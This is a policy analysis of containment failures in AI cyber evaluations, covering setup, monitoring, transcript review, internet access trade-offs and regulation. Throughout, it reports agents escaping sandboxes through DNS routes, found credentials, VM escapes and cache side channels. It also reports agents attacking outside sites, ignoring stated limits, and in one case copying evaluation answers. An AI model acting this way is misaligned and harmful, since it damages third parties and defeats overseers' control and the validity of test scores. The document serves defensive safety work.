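In late May 2026, about two months before anyone noticed the attacks, OpenAI published its playbook for third-party evaluations. The playbook gave evaluators detailed advice on getting a trustworthy score, including which harness to use, how large a budget to allow and how to check for reward hacking. It had no section on isolating the test environment, or on what to do if an agent attacked somebody outside it.

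The playbook mentioned some of the conditions that later contributed to the attacks, but only as things that could distort a model's score. It warned that test tasks are often accidentally impossible, which makes a model look weaker than it is, and that an agent with a browser might look up the answers. In a footnote, OpenAI said that harnesses built for longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to monitor, but it did not suggest how to monitor them.

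### Before the run

Irregular plans to document its test setups more clearly. In the haulage company example, the security firm and its customer would do this by listing the machines, stating that none can reach the internet, and naming the person to call if something goes wrong. This should take little work even on a 48-hour schedule, since a scenario keeps most of its setup from one model to the next.

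A written description of the setup would probably not have prevented the Irregular attacks by itself. Both sides already believed the network was sealed, so they would have recorded that and signed it. But the document would have given somebody a specific claim to test. At UK AISI, writing down the purpose of the internet connection might also have helped staff notice that the prompt didn't mention it.

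To test the claim that the environment is isolated, a script on each machine tries to reach an outside address, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The script takes seconds to run and would have exposed most of the routes that the Claude agents used.

The script has to do more than try to load web pages, though. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached the web through a misconfigured server for DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. A script that only tried to load a web page could have missed this route, as well as the one Mythos 5 took, which depended on credentials the agent found during the task.

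Anthropic asks partners to look for less obvious routes by letting the model attack its own sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, before the real test. The model studies the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This exercise takes more computing power and staff time than a script, and it carries some risk because a model that is good at hacking is trying to break out. It also can't reveal a fault that exists only in the live network, so the evaluator still needs the script.

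The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA gave similar advice in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for the most capable AI.) They recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, and that designers expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently. In early July, less than three weeks before its incident, UK AISI had described using AI models to look for misconfigurations on its own research platform. Such a search would not have flagged the connection that caused the incident, because the institute had opened it on purpose.

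Irregular now recommends checking fictional names again before each run, which is also quick. A search for the exact name would have caught the domain involved in the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases. It would not catch every similar name, and one model at Irregular ended up on a site whose name only resembled the target's.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by using a domain ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. But an agent would immediately recognise such a domain as part of a test. Registering the fictional company's domain would be more realistic and would cost little. An agent that ended up on the internet and looked up the company would then find a site belonging to the evaluator.

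Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution, and UK AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. These checks require someone to write a full solution and replay it, which can take a lot of skilled work on a hard range. In the UK AISI case, replaying the solution on the network might not have revealed the fault, which was in the prompt. A reviewer would also have had to compare the solution with the instructions the agent received.

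A task can also become impossible after it starts, as it did when the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint knocked its own target off the network. Checking the task before the run would not have revealed this problem.

The last repair before the run is to state the limits in the prompt. Anthropic wants every prompt to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated.

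Telling a model its limits takes only a few sentences and reduces realism little, since human security testers also work from a written scope. It would probably have helped most with Opus 4.7, since Mythos 5 and Astra sometimes carried on even when told their limits.

### During the run

Blocking all outbound traffic by default would have stopped every known attack at Irregular, whatever the agent believed. The one permitted connection would be to the model itself, and Anthropic also wants the keys to that connection kept outside the test environment. An agent that obtained a key might use it to run more copies of the model without supervision. The US agencies also specifically name unmonitored use of a model as a channel to block.

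If a test needs more connections, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend allowing only listed destinations and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise evaluators to use each machine only once where possible and to limit communication between agents. Single-use machines would not have been enough at UK AISI, because agents there left accounts and instructions on public websites for later agents to find.

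Limiting a test to a list of permitted sites doesn't prevent bad behaviour at those sites, so live monitoring still matters. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run a similar monitor and to give it the scope of the exercise.

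Ending the run automatically makes false alarms less disruptive. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops 1% of 5,000 harmless runs. The evaluator loses 50 runs, which would take about 43 minutes to replace at Irregular's pace. Staff would still want to review some alarms, but they would no longer have to review all of them before an attack could be stopped.

The lost runs may not be random, however. An agent that breaks into a database in an unusual way may look more suspicious than one that gets nowhere. If the monitor wrongly stopped 10 of the 31 successful runs in the haulage company example, the evaluator would count only 21 successes and underestimate the customer's model. Repeating the stopped runs might not correct this, because the monitor could flag the same successful method again. Evaluators therefore need to report how many runs the monitor ended and check whether those runs were likely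 to succeed.

Decoys produce fewer false alarms. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the agencies' suggestion to place canaries, which are items an agent should never touch, in the environment. For example, the security firm might leave a fake password on its scoring machine and get an alert whenever somebody tries it. But the firm can plant decoys only on its own systems, so a decoy would not have triggered an alert when Opus 4.7 went directly to a stranger's website.

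Evaluators also need rules for stopping a run before any misbehavior occurs. At Irregular, the environment shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours but left the agent running. Ending the run then would have prevented that attack with almost no effort. To prevent the incident with the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint, someone would have had to test the exit command beforehand. Under the US practices, operators should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, since an agent might otherwise keep working unwatched.

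### After the run

Reviewing transcripts can't prevent an attack, but a review within days would have given the victims months more to respond. Irregular is reading more of its transcripts by hand and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. UK AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Tools like this make each review faster, but rare cases remain hard to find in a large set of transcripts.

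The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the attacks. The complaint fairly describes Anthropic's systems at the time, since the company began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter also discusses evidence from outside the transcripts, which matters because Mythos 5 had reached a correct conclusion in its written reasoning and then abandoned it.

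An executive of the security firm Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the logs of the system an agent acts on should stay out of the agent's reach, and that investigators should treat the agent's account as a claim, not as evidence. For a test evaluator, this means storing network logs on a machine the agent can't access. Storage costs money, but network logs are far smaller than a full copy of the traffic and would show most of the connections that mattered in these cases.

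When an evaluator finds a fault, it has to work out which other customers were exposed. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", like the records companies keep of software changes. Those records show which version ran, its configuration, who approved it and what had changed. If an evaluator discovered a fault three months later, it could use the receipts to look up every affected test, and the contract would entitle each affected customer to be told.

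With such records, a firm in Irregular's position could find within minutes every run in an environment with an open connection. It could then send all affected customers the same notice on the same day. The notice would not have to name another customer or include a transcript, so confidentiality is a weak reason for delay. Sharing the transcripts is harder, and Irregular wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance how to do it.

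### What has been done, and what was only promised

| Organisation | Changes it reports having made | Promised or still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live blocking classifier, stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests, new rules for outside testers | Similar rules for partners with access to Mythos 5 |
| UK AISI | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, redesigned evaluations | Further phases of its security work |
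| Irregular | Closed the connection, disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the logs | Clearer setup documents, a systematic name check, a white paper |
| OpenAI | Moved its most advanced training offline and fixed flaws in its isolation | A review of third-party testing, announced in August |

In August, UK AISI committed to making three changes before resuming its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that less than two weeks later, a British minister confirmed the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

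Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and had restarted them under the new rules by 31 August. It says it follows the same rules internally. In September, Anthropic said partners must meet the rules before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also added tests that target the behaviour seen in its incidents, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no solution inside the permitted area. These tests should help Anthropic detect a similar tendency in a later model, but they do not secure a supplier's network.

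Irregular announced a white paper that would propose standards for internet access and secure cyber testing, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not appear to have come out by December 2026, four months after the announcement. Until it does, other evaluators can't compare their setups with the repaired one, and it is hard to judge whether Irregular has fixed one setting or changed how it builds tests.

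OpenAI said in August that it would carry out its review "in the coming weeks" and bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers. Its later move to offline training is a separate measure and doesn't change the network of an outside firm that tests the finished model.

For most of the reported changes, the only evidence is the account of the organisation that made them. Misconfigurations also appear to be common even at well-resourced developers. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. UK AISI's December results from Zero Energy, where a router was misconfigured, show that a range can still differ from its design after a major effort to improve security.

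### How much realism does internet access add?

Real attackers use the internet to download tools, look up new vulnerabilities and gather information about their targets. Irregular argues that a threat scenario without internet access can lose its purpose. An evaluator who cuts the connection may conclude that a model can't carry out an attack when the model only lacked a tool it would have had outside the test. The developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

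UK AISI now requires staff to justify each decision to grant internet access in its cyber ranges, and already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. Anthropic allows no internet access by default and considers exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

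InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, describes an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories want organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default. If a model stays connected, they want its permissions to reflect how poorly anyone can predict its behaviour.

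Irregular asks for internet access only in some tests, and the other positions allow exceptions, so the disagreement is mainly about how many tests need an exception. It would help to know how much a model's score falls without internet access, but Irregular has not published figures. An evaluator could measure this by giving the model the same task in a sealed network and in a closely watched one with limited access. If the model succeeded in 30 of 100 sealed runs and 31 of 100 connected ones, the connection would be hard to justify. If it succeeded in only 10 sealed runs and the connected result stayed at 31, the evaluator would have a reason to find out what the agent had been missing.

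Sealed tests can still reveal strong capabilities, as Astra's success on Zero Energy did. Internet access can also make a result less valid. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox's restrictions and copied evaluation answers from GitHub. If so, its score measured its ability to find the answers.

Agents often need material from the internet but not a live connection. If an agent needs hacking tools, the evaluator can copy them to a server inside the test network. At UK AISI, a local copy would have served the same purpose as the internet connection without letting agents open accounts or contact anyone on GitHub. The evaluator has to guess which tools an agent will need. If the agent requests one that is missing, staff can add it and run the task again, though this is awkward when the whole test has to finish in two or three days.

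OpenAI has done something similar on a much larger scale for training. Its agents browse an "offline world" of stored web pages without accessing live sites. This works well for reading, but a stored page can't create an account, send a text message or answer an agent that tries to deceive somebody, so evaluators can learn little from it about attacks that depend on other people's responses.

Simulated services, like the code reviewer in UK AISI's supply-chain test, fill some of that gap. Building convincing ones takes much more work than storing pages, and Astra still noticed some flaws in AISI's simulation. But the work is worthwhile for tests of how a model treats strangers, because no degree of realism would justify using real strangers.

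A narrow list of permitted websites gives the agent access to a small part of the real internet, which suits a test that requires current information from a known source. The list should exclude sites where users can post, or the gateway should let agents download from those sites but not upload to them. At UK AISI, a rule against uploads would have blocked the malicious code and the messages to maintainers, while a list that included GitHub without restricting uploads would have allowed both.

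OpenAI's models have broken out of environments the company believed were isolated, so isolation alone is not enough. After the July attack, OpenAI kept a few outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication, and set AI agents to attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company saying the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". Some agents escaped from virtual machines, the software computers that separate them from the underlying hardware. Others passed messages between supposedly isolated machines by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load.

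This search used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie, far more than a firm of about 45 people could easily afford. OpenAI contributed fixes to widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel. UK AISI has also published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers, a common and relatively light form of isolation. Smaller evaluators can use both, but they still have to install the fixes and check their own networks.

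### Rules for the evaluators

Unlike most of the new reporting demands, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA clearly covers testing firms. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend clearly stating the scope, restricting network access and testing the controls before use. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want operators to confirm that monitors, logs, lists of permitted connections and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

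If Irregular and its customers had followed this guidance, somebody would have checked the test environment. But the guidance is voluntary and came out three months after the discoveries. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that organisations following it should also start or resume work only if their senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Irregular's leaders would presumably have been satisfied in July, since they believed the network was sealed. The guidance protects outsiders only if senior leaders ask to see the results of a test.

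The agencies define an incident broadly enough to include what happened at UK AISI. An agent can cause one by compromising an "implicit" limit, so an evaluator can't excuse an attack because the prompt didn't forbid it. The definition excludes actions that result from an adversary's hidden instructions. That exception could be hard to apply when the instructions come from another agent in the same test. The Mythos 5 agent's attempts to instruct other AI systems suggest this might happen.

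The Mitiga executive objects that the guidance is written for AI companies and leaves out their victims. This is partly unfair, because the practices include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But a small business with weak passwords would learn little from the guidance about recognising a stray test agent in its logs.

Other national bodies are also working on guidance. On 12 October, UK AISI published its view of the practices that AI organisations most urgently need and how it would help develop them. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes this as technical guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. Australia's government cyber security site has a publication called *Securing AI testing environments*. The open letter reported by InfoCom asks for an international body to set containment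 standards, so that a supplier with customers in several countries would not have to choose between different rules.

California's bill AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors. Registration can show customers who is doing the work and give people somewhere to report misconduct, but it doesn't establish that a particular test network is closed. The bill would not in itself have required anyone to check Irregular's environment.

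Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits of large AI developers. An auditor might ask how a developer supervises its suppliers, and a good one could have asked Anthropic for proof that Irregular's network was sealed. But auditors who review a company's safety procedures don't check the network before each run, so they could approve a sensible procedure and miss a connection that somebody opened later.

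The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models in many cases. It also calls for evaluators to have appropriate access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Its general provisions on careful testing could support a check of outbound connections, but they don't specify one.

Accreditation could bring checks on the isolation of test environments closer to the tests themselves. Accreditation bodies already assess laboratories that analyse materials or medical samples. A similar scheme for AI evaluators could require a written isolation procedure, records showing that staff followed it, and an occasional surprise inspection. An evaluator that skipped the isolation check would lose its accreditation. The scheme would cost small firms and non-profits proportionately more, and could leave developers with even fewer evaluators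 to choose from. Assessors would also need enough technical skill to notice when a firm's records describe a different network from the one it uses.

For now, an evaluator is most likely to check its network if a developer makes this a condition of access to its model. Anthropic sets this condition, and a firm that refuses it can't run unreleased Anthropic models that lack cyber safeguards. But Anthropic also decides whether a partner has complied and when to allow an exception. Irregular has tested models for at least four developers, and unless the others set the same condition, it could have to verify that its network is sealed when it tests for one developer but not when it tests for another.
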